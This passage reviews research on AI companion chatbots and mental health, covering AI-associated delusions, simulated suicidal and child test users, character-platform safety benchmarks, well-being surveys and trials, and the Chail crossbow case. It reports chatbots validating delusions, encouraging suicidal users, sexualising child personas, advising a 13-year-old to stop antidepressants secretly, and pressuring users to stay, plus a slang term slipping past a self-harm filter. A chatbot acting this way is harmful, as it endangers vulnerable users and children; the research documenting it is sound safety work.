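The popular name implies that AI causes the illness, which is disputed. Sarma and Pierre therefore prefer "AI-associated psychosis", and *An Echo Chamber of One* uses that term for the same reason. The word "psychosis" is also questionable because it normally covers hallucinations and disordered thinking too, whereas most reported cases involve only delusions. Hallucinations appear in only 6 of the 185 accounts, which favours another proposed term, "AI-associated delusions".

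*An Echo Chamber of One* describes some advantages of making chatbot-related psychosis a formal diagnosis. Doctors would be more likely to ask about chatbots, researchers could agree on what counts as a case, and regulators could log cases as they log the side effects of medicines. The article also gives reasons to wait. Existing diagnoses can already record chatbot use as a contributing factor, and a label centred on psychosis could draw attention away from other harms, such as the eating disorders in the Danish notes.

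Clinicians seem to dislike the term "AI psychosis" more than they doubt the problem. In an early 2026 survey of a digital psychiatry society, 58 of the 94 members who answered called the idea misleading but concerning, and 8 called it overblown, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. Members of such a society are unlikely to be typical psychiatrists.

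### What a comparison would need

None of these studies can show whether heavy chatbot users become psychotic more often than similar people who use chatbots less. The Vanderbilt study compared only patients who were already psychotic and whose notes mentioned AI.

The most direct test would be to follow people from before they fall ill and record their chatbot use, sleep, drug use, medication and family history. The study would have to be very large. Suppose 3 in 10,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year and heavy chatbot use doubles the risk. In a year, researchers would expect about six cases among 10,000 heavy users and three among 10,000 similar people who are not heavy users, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 people in each group, they would expect about 60 cases and 30, which would be hard to explain by chance.

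A cheaper design would start with people who have just had a first episode and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of healthy people of the same age and background. Dated chat logs would matter because patients and families looking for an explanation may remember more chatbot use than there was. The logs could also show whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms.

The estimated harm also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a chatbot that validates one may do less extra damage than its replies suggest. The ward that treated the man in his thirties banned him from using ChatGPT, and he improved, but he was also sleeping, taking olanzapine and away from drugs. Hospitals could test the chatbot's role without exposing anyone to more risk by giving a randomly chosen half of such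 patients extra help to stay off chatbots. Any difference in recovery would show how much the chatbot had been keeping the illness going, but not what had started it.

Sarma's group at the University of California, San Francisco, is inviting psychiatric patients to send in their chat logs, which it will compare with what it knows about their mental health. That could settle whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first in individual cases.

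## Test accounts posing as children and people in crisis

Relatives and clinicians usually hear about a conversation after something has gone wrong. Researchers can instead test how an app treats a child or a suicidal user by posing as one, writing what that person might write and recording the replies. This puts no vulnerable person at risk. It also lets researchers present the same user to several apps, which they cannot do with donated logs or reviews.

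### Writing the user

A tester starts with a profile of a made-up user, including their age, circumstances, worries and way of typing. A person or a language model plays that user for a set time or number of messages. A person or a model then rates the app's replies against a list of behaviours. The audit of farewells used this method, with a user who did little more than make small talk and say goodbye.

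A language model playing a user can slip out of character, so *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* used a program that scored how well each simulated message fitted the profile before sending it to the app.

The tester's choices can affect the result as much as the app does. A test user who keeps returning to a dangerous topic gives the chatbot more chances to fail. The length of the conversation also matters, as Liao and colleagues found when risks rose in their longer simulated conversations. On an app with millions of characters, the tester has to pick a few. Raters must also decide what counts as harm, for example whether a hug from a cartoon hero does.

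### Six simulated people in crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Most of the researchers work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency.

Researchers wrote profiles of a 13-year-old girl, a 17-year-old boy, a 19-year-old man, a 26-year-old woman, a 42-year-old man and a 68-year-old widow. Each profile had two versions, one in which the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan and one in which the user also had a plan. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, played the user for 20 turns.

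The team ran each version ten times on eight chatbots, for 960 conversations in all. Four were companions: Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader). The rest were general-purpose chatbots. The researchers used the public apps in mid-2026, so the chatbots had the hidden instructions and filters that ordinary users encounter, which the DelusionEval tests lacked.

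OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then rated every turn on three scales. It placed the user's risk at one of five levels and judged whether the chatbot had recognised, partly recognised or missed that risk. It also flagged nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user or describing methods, and seven protective ones, such as referring the user to a crisis service. A reply could receive several flags.

| Chatbot | Harmful flags per chat, user without a plan | Harmful flags per chat, user with a plan | Chats with five or more harmful flags |
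|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 12.2 | 17.9 | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 14.8 | 19.7 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 10.6 | 21.2 | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5 | 3.7 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 10.0% |

If the paper gives no total for a version, the total in the table is the sum of that version's counts for the nine behaviours. These sums can differ slightly from the published averages.

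The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags for harm per chat, and the general-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0. Excluding Grok, the general-purpose chatbots averaged about 2.7. Grok received as many flags overall as Replika, a companion app.

When the user had a suicide plan, GPT-5.5 and Gemini received fewer flags for harm, but every companion received more. In 170 of the 240 companion chats with a user who had a plan, at least one reply glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave information about methods. In one conversation, the widow said she was about to carry out her plan, and Replika wished her a peaceful night.

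Companions also rarely directed people to help. They made any crisis referral in only 5.4% of chats with users who had no plan and 17.9% of chats with those who did. General-purpose chatbots made one in 82.9% and 96.7% of chats, respectively. This is probably the most reliable comparison in the study, because it is easier to identify a referral than, say, to judge whether a reply validated a harmful belief.

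Chatbots sometimes recognised the danger and still responded harmfully. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its chats, yet more than four in five of them had at least five flags for harm. The Character.AI therapist recognised one man's suicidal thoughts but mocked his drinking and told him his family was disappointed.

The type of character changed the kind of harm more than the amount. The bully shamed users who had no plan 4.6 times per chat, while the best friend almost never did. When users had a plan, the best friend was flagged for harm slightly more often than the bully, partly because it more often endorsed their hopeless beliefs and their plans.

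### How far to trust the ratings

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but the paper reports no human check of GPT-5.4's labels on the conversations. Model annotators flagged too much in the Replika and delusion studies, and some of the flags here look strict. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged Grok for telling a girl who wanted to disappear that her feelings were real and mattered, although the same reply gave her two crisis lines.

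Only four of the six experts accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care", which accounts for 5.8 of the 19.2 harmful flags in the average companion chat with a user who had a plan. With or without those flags, companions received about three and a half times as many as general-purpose chatbots. A strict judge would inflate the counts for every chatbot, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the counts. The judge, GPT-5.4, may rate GPT-5.5 too favourably because both are OpenAI models, but Anthropic's Claude did better than GPT-5.5.

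The averages depend heavily on which users were simulated. In chats with a plan, the companions averaged 29.2 harmful flags per chat with the widow and 8.9 with the 26-year-old woman. Liao, Lim and colleagues also wrote the profiles for Singapore, where people mix languages and use a local form of English. Some chatbots may handle that less well than American English.

### Villains, friends and stereotypes

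Three characters are a tiny sample of the characters on Character.AI. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) tested about 200 characters on each of 16 platforms, half of them the most popular and half picked at random. It left out single-companion apps such as Replika.

Each character answered 50 questions from a standard set of 5,000 about topics such as fraud, hate and illegal acts. A model trained to judge the safety of answers rated 65.1% of the characters' answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% of answers from ten general-purpose models. The unsafe share ranged from just under 39% to about 80% across the platforms.

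The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so these figures don't show how often characters give unsafe replies in ordinary use. Few people ask a companion character for help with fraud, for example. The researchers also asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, which gave a character two chances to say something unsafe. Each chat ended there, so the test could not detect problems that develop over a long conversation.

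Wei and colleagues' study was large enough to compare characters. They subtracted each platform's average from its characters' scores, so that an unsafe platform would not make all its characters look unusually unsafe. Villains, criminals and sex workers had rates of unsafe answers more than 15 percentage points above their platform's average. Cruel, vain or corrupt characters were about 13 points above it, and humble or optimistic ones about 10 points below. These traits overlap, so the figures do not isolate the effect of each one.

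Popular characters had higher unsafe rates than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. A tester who picks only popular characters may therefore find a higher unsafe rate than one who picks at random, although more users encounter popular characters.

A character's race made almost no difference to its overall score. Male, female and non-binary characters hardly differed either. Characters to which gender did not apply, such as objects or groups, were slightly safer, and this accounted for the statistically significant result for gender.

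A character can answer such questions safely and still be a racial stereotype. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) told three language models to answer two psychological questionnaires as a person of a given race, gender, income and age. All three models made Asian men 5 to 12 points more submissive than otherwise identical white men, on a scale from 16 to 80.

The other questionnaire measured aggression on a scale from 29 to 145, and the results differed by model. With Ministral-14B, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men scored 21 to 33 points higher than white men, mainly because its white personas scored unusually low. With Qwen 3.5-9B, the same groups scored 8 to 10 points higher than white men. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference for these groups.

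A model filling in a questionnaire may behave differently from a companion in conversation. Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who used AI companions and let them talk to a prototype. Some objected when the prototype drew attention to its race but still expected it to respond in a culturally distinctive way. The participants disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypes, so even human raters would have trouble counting stereotypes.

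### Fifty hours on children's accounts

The best-known figures on children come from *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (ParentsTogether Action, 2025), which describes tests of Character.AI by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. Adult testers played five children aged 12 to 15 on accounts registered to minors, and stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation. The app therefore had two signs that it was dealing with a child.

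The testers chose ten characters likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They chatted with each of the 50 for 15 minutes, then talked for longer to the 26 that offered ideas, asked questions and took up the child's topics. They recorded 669 harmful interactions in about 50 hours, counting each harmful reply as one.

| Category | Harmful replies | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
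| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 5.9 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 3.5 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 2.0 |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 1.2 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 0.9 |
| Total | 669 | 13.4 |

Adult characters pursued romantic or sexual relationships with testers who had said they were children, and several told them to keep the relationship secret from their parents. Characters also claimed to be real people. A character based on Rey from *Star Wars* suggested that a 13-year-old stop taking her prescribed antidepressant and coached her on hiding this from her parents. When testers took breaks, many characters sent messages urging them to come back.

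Character.AI had already introduced protections for teenagers, but they worked inconsistently. Its filter blocked some sexual messages, but the conversation could then continue. It also blocked a tester's direct mention of self-harm and offered a helpline, but it let through a slang term for it, and the character replied "that sounds nice". When a character playing a therapist asked the tester's child persona her age, the filter blocked the answer "13".

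ParentsTogether Action called for Character.AI to be limited to adults. Its report included no reply from the company. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, so the tests were of a service it no longer officially offers to minors. But an age limit works only if the app can tell who is a child. In 2026 Liao, Lim and colleagues could still run their simulated 13-year-old on Character.AI, presumably through an account with an adult's date of birth.

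Common Sense Media assessed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika with a mental health laboratory at Stanford University, and its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) also concluded that minors should stay off these apps. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids' Friends* describes the age checks on Nomi and Replika, and Character.AI's protections for teenagers, as easy to bypass. It adds that the companions readily went along with what users wanted, even when that could be harmful, and reinforced racial and gender stereotypes.

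### Why thirteen an hour is not a child's average

The testers counted 669 harmful replies in 50 hours, which is about 13 an hour, or one every four and a half minutes. They published their transcripts, so someone else could check the count. If the count held up, the rate would apply only to those testers.

Using these tests to estimate how many harmful replies an ordinary child receives means assuming that the child talks to the same characters in the same way as the testers did. On that assumption, a child who spent 80 minutes a day on Character.AI, an average once reported for its users, would receive almost 18 harmful replies a day.

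The first round of short chats took about 12.5 hours, so roughly three quarters of the 50 hours were spent on the 26 characters that passed the screening. A character willing to discuss any topic a child raised was more likely to pass, and probably more likely to say something harmful. The testers also raised some of the sensitive topics themselves. One asked a homework-helper character to buy him alcohol. It refused, but when he asked about "gummies", presumably containing cannabis, it suggested getting someone over 18 to buy them.

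The definitions are also broad. Grooming includes flirting, excessive praise and non-sexual cuddling with an adult character, and manipulation includes "mimicking human connection". Some of this is troubling from an adult character who knows the user is 12, but it is far less serious than advice to stop taking medication. Because each reply counted separately, a single romantic scene could supply many of the 296 replies in the grooming category. The report includes no measure of whether two people would have counted the same replies.

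There is no total for harmless replies either. If the characters sent one reply a minute, 669 would be about 22% of their replies, or about 7% at three a minute.

The true rate could be higher than 13 an hour for some children. A lonely child might return to one character for months, while the testers in the longer round averaged about an hour and a half with each of the 26 characters. A real child might also be drawn into a romantic storyline more easily than an adult tester watching for one.

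The tests do show what the app allowed on an account registered to a minor. One authentic transcript is enough to show this, and it doesn't matter much who raised the topic, because the protections should also work for a child who asks about drugs or sex. App reviews could not establish this, since nobody could verify the reviewers' ages.

Independent researchers would need a random sample of minors' conversations to learn what a typical child encounters, and only the company could supply one. Testers could at least play each profile in several ways, from a child who only discusses homework to one who keeps testing the limits, and report the results of each separately.

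### Inferring a response policy from real conversations

Most tests with these accounts also end before a relationship has had time to develop. Chu and colleagues avoided this by studying real users. They analysed 145 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, after removing roleplays in which the user was not speaking as themselves. They added 386 conversations from a study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks.

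Google's Gemini 3 Flash model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress with an outside cause, distress from within or a strong belief, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. Its agreement with two human coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 and 0.59, similar to the 0.66 between the coders themselves. One reply type combined pushback, boundary-setting and referrals to outside help, and the model identified only about a third of the replies that the human coders placed in it.

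The researchers wanted each chatbot's response policy, meaning the probability of each type of reply when the user is in a given state. The simplest way to estimate it is to count. If users expressed inner distress 100 times and the chatbot gave advice 40 times, the probability of advice is 40%. Counts are unreliable for rare states, so the team used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The method gives every type of reply a value, Q, which also reflects the user states that tend to follow, and converts the values into probabilities:

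probability of reply *a* in state *s* = exp(Q(*s*, *a*)) / sum of exp(Q(*s*, *b*)) over all reply types *b*

If the value of a follow-up question is 0.7 higher than that of advice, the chatbot is about twice as likely to ask a question as to give advice, because exp(0.7) is about 2. These rewards describe the chatbot's behaviour and do not show what the company trained the model to do. On conversations held back for testing, the method predicted replies about as well as adjusted counts did, so its main advantage is in rare states.

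When users expressed inner distress, the GPT-4.1 chatbot was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its conversations involved 112 characters. Some of these gaps may come from differences between the users, since the companion users chose which chats to donate and the GPT-4.1 users were taking part in a study.

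Over the four weeks, the GPT-4.1 chatbot became less likely to ask a follow-up question, a change that a single test session would miss. The likelihood fell by about 6.5 percentage points a week after distress with an outside cause and 8.3 points after inner distress. A separate analysis based on simple counts confirmed the first decline, but the second was no longer statistically significant. The chatbot also set boundaries and referred users elsewhere more often, but direct pushback hardly increased.

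Chu and colleagues treat the decline in questions as a loss, because follow-up questions can help people work through distress instead of dwelling on it. But the chatbot kept a memory of earlier sessions, so by the fourth week it may already have had some of the answers. Repeating the study with the memory switched off for half the participants would help to show whether this explains the decline.

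## Surveys and trials on users' well-being

To learn how chatbot users fare, researchers have surveyed them, sometimes twice, and have run trials in which people were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not, or to use different kinds of chatbot. Test accounts can show what a chatbot writes to a suicidal user, but they can't be used to measure well-being because the user is invented.

### 1,131 Character.AI users

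The most detailed survey appears in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Its lead author, Yutong Zhang of Stanford University, is not the Zhang who led the Replika taxonomy.

The team recruited 1,131 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. All had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. They earned $4 for a ten-minute survey, and 237 of them earned another $20 by donating chats, which totalled 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages.

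Participants rated six aspects of their well-being, including loneliness, life satisfaction and support from others, and the researchers averaged the answers. Questions about how intensively people used chatbots covered time spent, the number of chatbots, emotional connection and whether chatbots were part of their daily routine, so a high score reflects enthusiasm as well as hours. Participants also said how willing they were to confide in chatbots and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters.

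### Stated motives and actual conversations

Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words.

The researchers then checked the donated chats, using one language model to summarise each conversation and another to classify the summary. Three people reviewed a sample and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. By this measure, 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation classified as companionship.

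That doesn't mean most users misreported their motives. Romantic roleplay appeared in 68.0% of the conversations, and someone who writes a love story with a vampire may want entertainment, company or both. A question that allows only one answer hides mixed motives, and a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can mistake a story for a relationship.

The paper also reports that 47.8% of donors who had not chosen companionship had at least one such conversation. This is consistent with the 92.9% figure only if about 86% of donors had chosen companionship as their main reason.

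### Who reported lower well-being

People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being on all three measures, after accounting for age, gender, relationship status and how intensively they used chatbots.

| Measure of companionship | Difference in well-being | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as their main reason | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
| Described the chatbot as a companion | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 |
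| Larger share of companionship conversations in donated chats | −0.27 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues call these figures standardised, but they evidently left well-being on its original scale, because the baseline in their models is about 4.6 instead of zero. If so, people who came mainly for company scored about half a point lower than other users on what appears to be a seven-point scale. The gap is noticeable, but many of them would still score higher than the average user who came for something else.

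Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ). The association did not hold in the smaller group who donated chats.

The gap in well-being between people who used chatbots for company and other users was 0.40 points at average intensity of use and 0.71 points one standard deviation above it. It widened because, among people who came for other reasons, more intensive users reported higher well-being. Among companionship users, well-being was about the same at every level of intensity (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 points per standard deviation).

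Among people who came for company, those one standard deviation more willing to confide in a chatbot scored about 0.3 points lower on well-being. Confiding in a chatbot may do little good, or people in trouble may have more to confide. The second explanation is plausible because 60.8% of the highly personal disclosures in the donated chats concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts.

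Both patterns depend on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason. Neither was statistically significant when the researchers used participants' own descriptions instead.

People with fewer confidants were more likely to choose companionship and also had lower well-being, which could explain part of the gap. The models behind the table above don't adjust for the number of confidants. In a model that does, the difference for people who chose companionship shrinks from 0.48 to 0.22 points and is only just statistically significant. That model also leaves out intensity, so the number of confidants may not explain the whole reduction.

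*AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a Stanford University article about the study, makes claims the data do not support. According to its summary, users with limited offline networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell how anyone felt before. The article also links intensive use by people with small networks to poor well-being. People with small networks had lower well-being overall, but among them, more intensive users reported higher well-being than lighter users.

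### Which came first

Suppose a student moves to a new city, knows nobody and starts talking to a companion app every evening. In a survey that winter, she reports that she is lonely and uses the app a lot. She may use the app because she is lonely, or be lonely because she spends her evenings on it instead of with classmates, or both.

Something else could cause both. KRDO, an American broadcaster, describes a report on young people in which loneliness and number of friends barely predicted dependent use of AI. Feeling like a burden to others predicted it much better. A teenager who feels that way might both avoid friends and prefer talking to an AI, which can't get tired of them.

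Surveying the same people again can show which change came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, probably including most of those in the earlier study. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number whose descriptions mentioned companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some people who had come for other reasons seem to have grown attached.

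People who used chatbots more heavily at the start tended to use them more heavily a year later, and heavier users at that point had lower well-being. This indirect link was tiny. A person whose intensity of use at the start was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through this link. Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later.

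The team also found that people who were more engaged with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and that those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They see this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. They also measured follow-up chatbot use and follow-up well-being at the same time, so they couldn't tell which of those two affected the other. They did not test whether unhappy people went on to use chatbots more.

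The loss of 63% of participants is another problem. Many had left Prolific, but intensive users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but adjustment cannot recover the missing participants' answers.

Another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, suggests that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, and that doing so may make them lonelier over time (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). A breakup between the study's two surveys could also produce this pattern by making someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot.

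### What chance can settle

Random assignment controls for such hidden causes. If a coin toss decides who gets a chatbot, the two groups should contain similar numbers of lonely people, people who recently went through a breakup and teenagers who feel like a burden. A later difference between the groups is then probably due to the chatbot.

The largest of these trials tested ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and in whether they discussed set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked.

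On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it. The researchers note that holidays or the time of year could have caused them.

The differences between groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points higher than those who could talk about anything, but they were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned either of the chatbot's two voices were slightly less lonely than those who typed. How lonely people had been at the start mattered far more than which group they were in.

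Even these comparisons do not rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long people chatted. People given the expressive voice chatted for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for those given text. Someone who chatted for six minutes was therefore average in the voice group but unusually keen in the text group. Adjusting for time brings back some of the differences between people that random assignment was supposed to remove.

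People who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted. Participants who had a bad month may have turned to ChatGPT more, so this result has the same weakness as the surveys.

Unlike the ChatGPT trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatbot use with an activity that didn't involve a chatbot. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. After one week and after two, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others (1.95 compared with 1.46 after the first week). The chatbot may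 have encouraged them to see people, or it may have left them wanting something it could not provide.

Other experiments have found less loneliness after chatbot use. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) describes one at the University of British Columbia in which students' loneliness fell by about 2% after they talked to a chatbot and by about 9% after they talked to other students. Antipov gives no margin of error, and the 2% fall is small enough to be due to chance. The larger fall among those who talked to a person suggests that a chatbot is a poor replacement for human company where it is available, but it is little evidence of how a chatbot affects someone who has nobody to talk to at night.

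### Why the trials disagree

A companion app can look helpful or useless depending on what researchers compare it with. The British Columbia result would look modestly encouraging if the comparison had not included students who talked to one another. Word games are also a demanding comparison, but for a different reason: a pleasant daily routine may itself do people some good.

A conversation may lift someone's mood for an hour without changing how lonely they are a month later. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study based partly on social media posts. Aledavood, one of the researchers, warns users not to assume that what feels good now will benefit them in the long term.

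PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* reports an experiment in which emotionally intelligent chatbots improved users' psychological well-being but reduced their social well-being. Feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both changes. A trial that measured only one kind of well-being would have missed the opposite effect on the other.

In the ChatGPT trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day on the task. A month of short chats with an assigned chatbot is a weak test of how companion apps affect people who chose a companion, named it and talk to it for an hour every night. Researchers could randomly assign some of these users to cut back, but those who agreed to take part might be the least attached.

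The apps also differ, so a trial of one cannot establish the effects of the others. In To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, researchers who studied companion apps argue that some focus on being exciting and do little to make users feel heard. They still think debates about long-term effects should consider the apps' potential to reduce loneliness.

### How many young people use AI for company

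The Gallup survey covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and the survey found more loneliness among these users. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led these users to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained the link. Antipov gives the exact sample as 15,925, slightly below the "more than 16,000" in Gault's article, and says the interviews took place between May and August 2026.

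About 93% of these young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, users were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low. Nearly half of users in Australia rated it as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. People may expect less of a chatbot than of a friend, so high ratings for the two may not be comparable.

Other surveys found far higher use. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* found that 72% of American teenagers had used a companion at least once, for any reason, and Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) put use at four in five British people aged 18 to 24. Much of the difference comes from what the surveys asked. When Common Sense Media asked about using companions for social interaction and relationships, including roleplay and emotional support, the share was about one in three,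 close to Gallup's figure.

### What users say about benefits and harms

In Elon University's survey of 1,000 American companion users, most of whom used ChatGPT, 51% agreed that talking to AI helped when they were stressed or upset, and 59% agreed that it gave them the support they needed. After chatting, 77% often or sometimes felt better, while 16% often or sometimes felt worse; some people presumably belong to both groups. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI.

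The survey also comes closest to asking users directly about the behaviours described so far. Besides the 35% who found their chatbot too agreeable and the 27% who thought it wanted to keep them talking, smaller groups reported more worrying experiences:

| "At times", the chatbot ... | Share of companion users |
|---|---|
| makes them feel less in touch with reality | 15% |
| makes them feel lonely | 7% |
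| discourages them from talking with other people | 6% |
| hurts their feelings | 4% |

None of these figures is a rate of harassment, manipulation or reinforced delusions. "At times" could mean once or every day. A user might feel less in touch with reality after losing track of time in a fantasy story, which is very different from believing that a chatbot is a trapped spirit. Hurt feelings could come from an insult or from frank feedback on a poem. The questions listed in the published report include none about unwanted sexual messages.

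In Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers, 34% of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though such incidents were infrequent (Malay Mail, 2025). The question was broad, so the answers might cover sexual advances, but also clumsy jokes or chatbots that sounded too human.

No survey yet gives a reliable rate for harassment, pressure to stay or the reinforcement of false beliefs. Better survey questions would name a specific behaviour and period, such as whether, in the past month, a chatbot continued a sexual conversation after the user told it to stop. Researchers could then compare the answers with chat logs donated by some of the respondents.

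### What people can and will report

Answers to even a precise question about harassment depend on memory. A user may remember one frightening message for years and forget dozens of small pleas to stay in the chat. People also struggle to estimate habits such as time online, and the Character.AI study relied on participants' own estimates.

Shame also affects how people answer surveys. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study which found that the term "AI companion" carried a stigma for many young people, who rejected the idea of synthetic relationships. The term "AI character" worked better. A survey that uses "AI companion" may miss people who talk to a character every night but wouldn't call it a companion.

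Surveys will also undercount delusions, because users who can't recognise their beliefs as delusions won't report them. Surveys can miss sycophancy in the same way, because a user who thinks the chatbot is right to take their side in every argument has no reason to say it agrees too much.

The people who answer are also unusual in some respects. The two Character.AI studies covered English-speaking American adults who take paid surveys, and donating chats required a browser extension, which favoured people comfortable with computers. Gallup included users under 18, but its online questionnaire could not show what their chatbots had written.

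### Agreement, disagreement and averages

The Stanford workshop report presented by Linthicum treats the net effect of companions as an open question. It lists possible benefits, including less loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, practice with social skills and support for people with few other options. The same features can also lead to dependency, isolation and manipulation. The participants, who included researchers, campaigners and staff from several AI companies, broadly favoured companions that help people build human relationships over ones that replace them.

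They disagreed about how far to restrict erotic roleplay for adults, how much intimacy a companion should encourage and when protection becomes paternalism. Better data on well-being could inform these disputes but not settle them, because they are partly about how much risk adults should be free to take.

The Character.AI survey's five authors also co-wrote the report, which draws on their survey, so the report does not independently confirm their results. Two of the report's other authors work for Anthropic.

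Even a reliable estimate of the average effect on well-being is compatible with severe harm to a few people. Suppose 1,000 people use a companion app for a year. Well-being rises by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale for 990 of them and falls by 3 points for the other 10. The average still rises by about 0.07 points, so the app would appear mildly beneficial in a trial that reported only the average.

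A trial may also be too small to include anyone who suffers a rare harm. If a chatbot contributed to a psychotic episode or a suicide in one user in 10,000 each year, a trial with 981 people over four weeks would have less than a 1% chance of including even one case.

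## Court records: an assassination plot, a stalking campaign and a teenager's death

Court cases can reveal harms that are too rare to show up in experiments, and lawyers can obtain evidence that researchers cannot. A British judge made detailed findings about a man who told his Replika companion that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. An American man admitted using chatbots to impersonate a woman he was stalking. A lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user was settled, so its main claims remain allegations.

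### The plot to kill the Queen

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a Replika companion called Sarai. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it (RNZ, 2023), an average of over 200 a day.

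The judge, Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, dated the main exchanges and the preparations that came before them.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan and applies for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas", after a royal residence |
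| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
| 11 December | He says he will probably die, and Sarai replies that it wants to prevent that and that his purpose is to live |
| 13 December | He asks if he is mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai says it doesn't think so |
| 17 December | He says he believes his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
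| 22 December | He asks if he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him that this would be all right |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day, and Sarai says it would never let that happen but agrees that they will be united in death |

Chail had the plan and the crossbow before he first messaged Sarai, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea. Hilliard also found that the idea "was not itself a product of mental illness". In his view, Chail became psychotic later, in September at the earliest, and the psychosis centred on what already preoccupied him.

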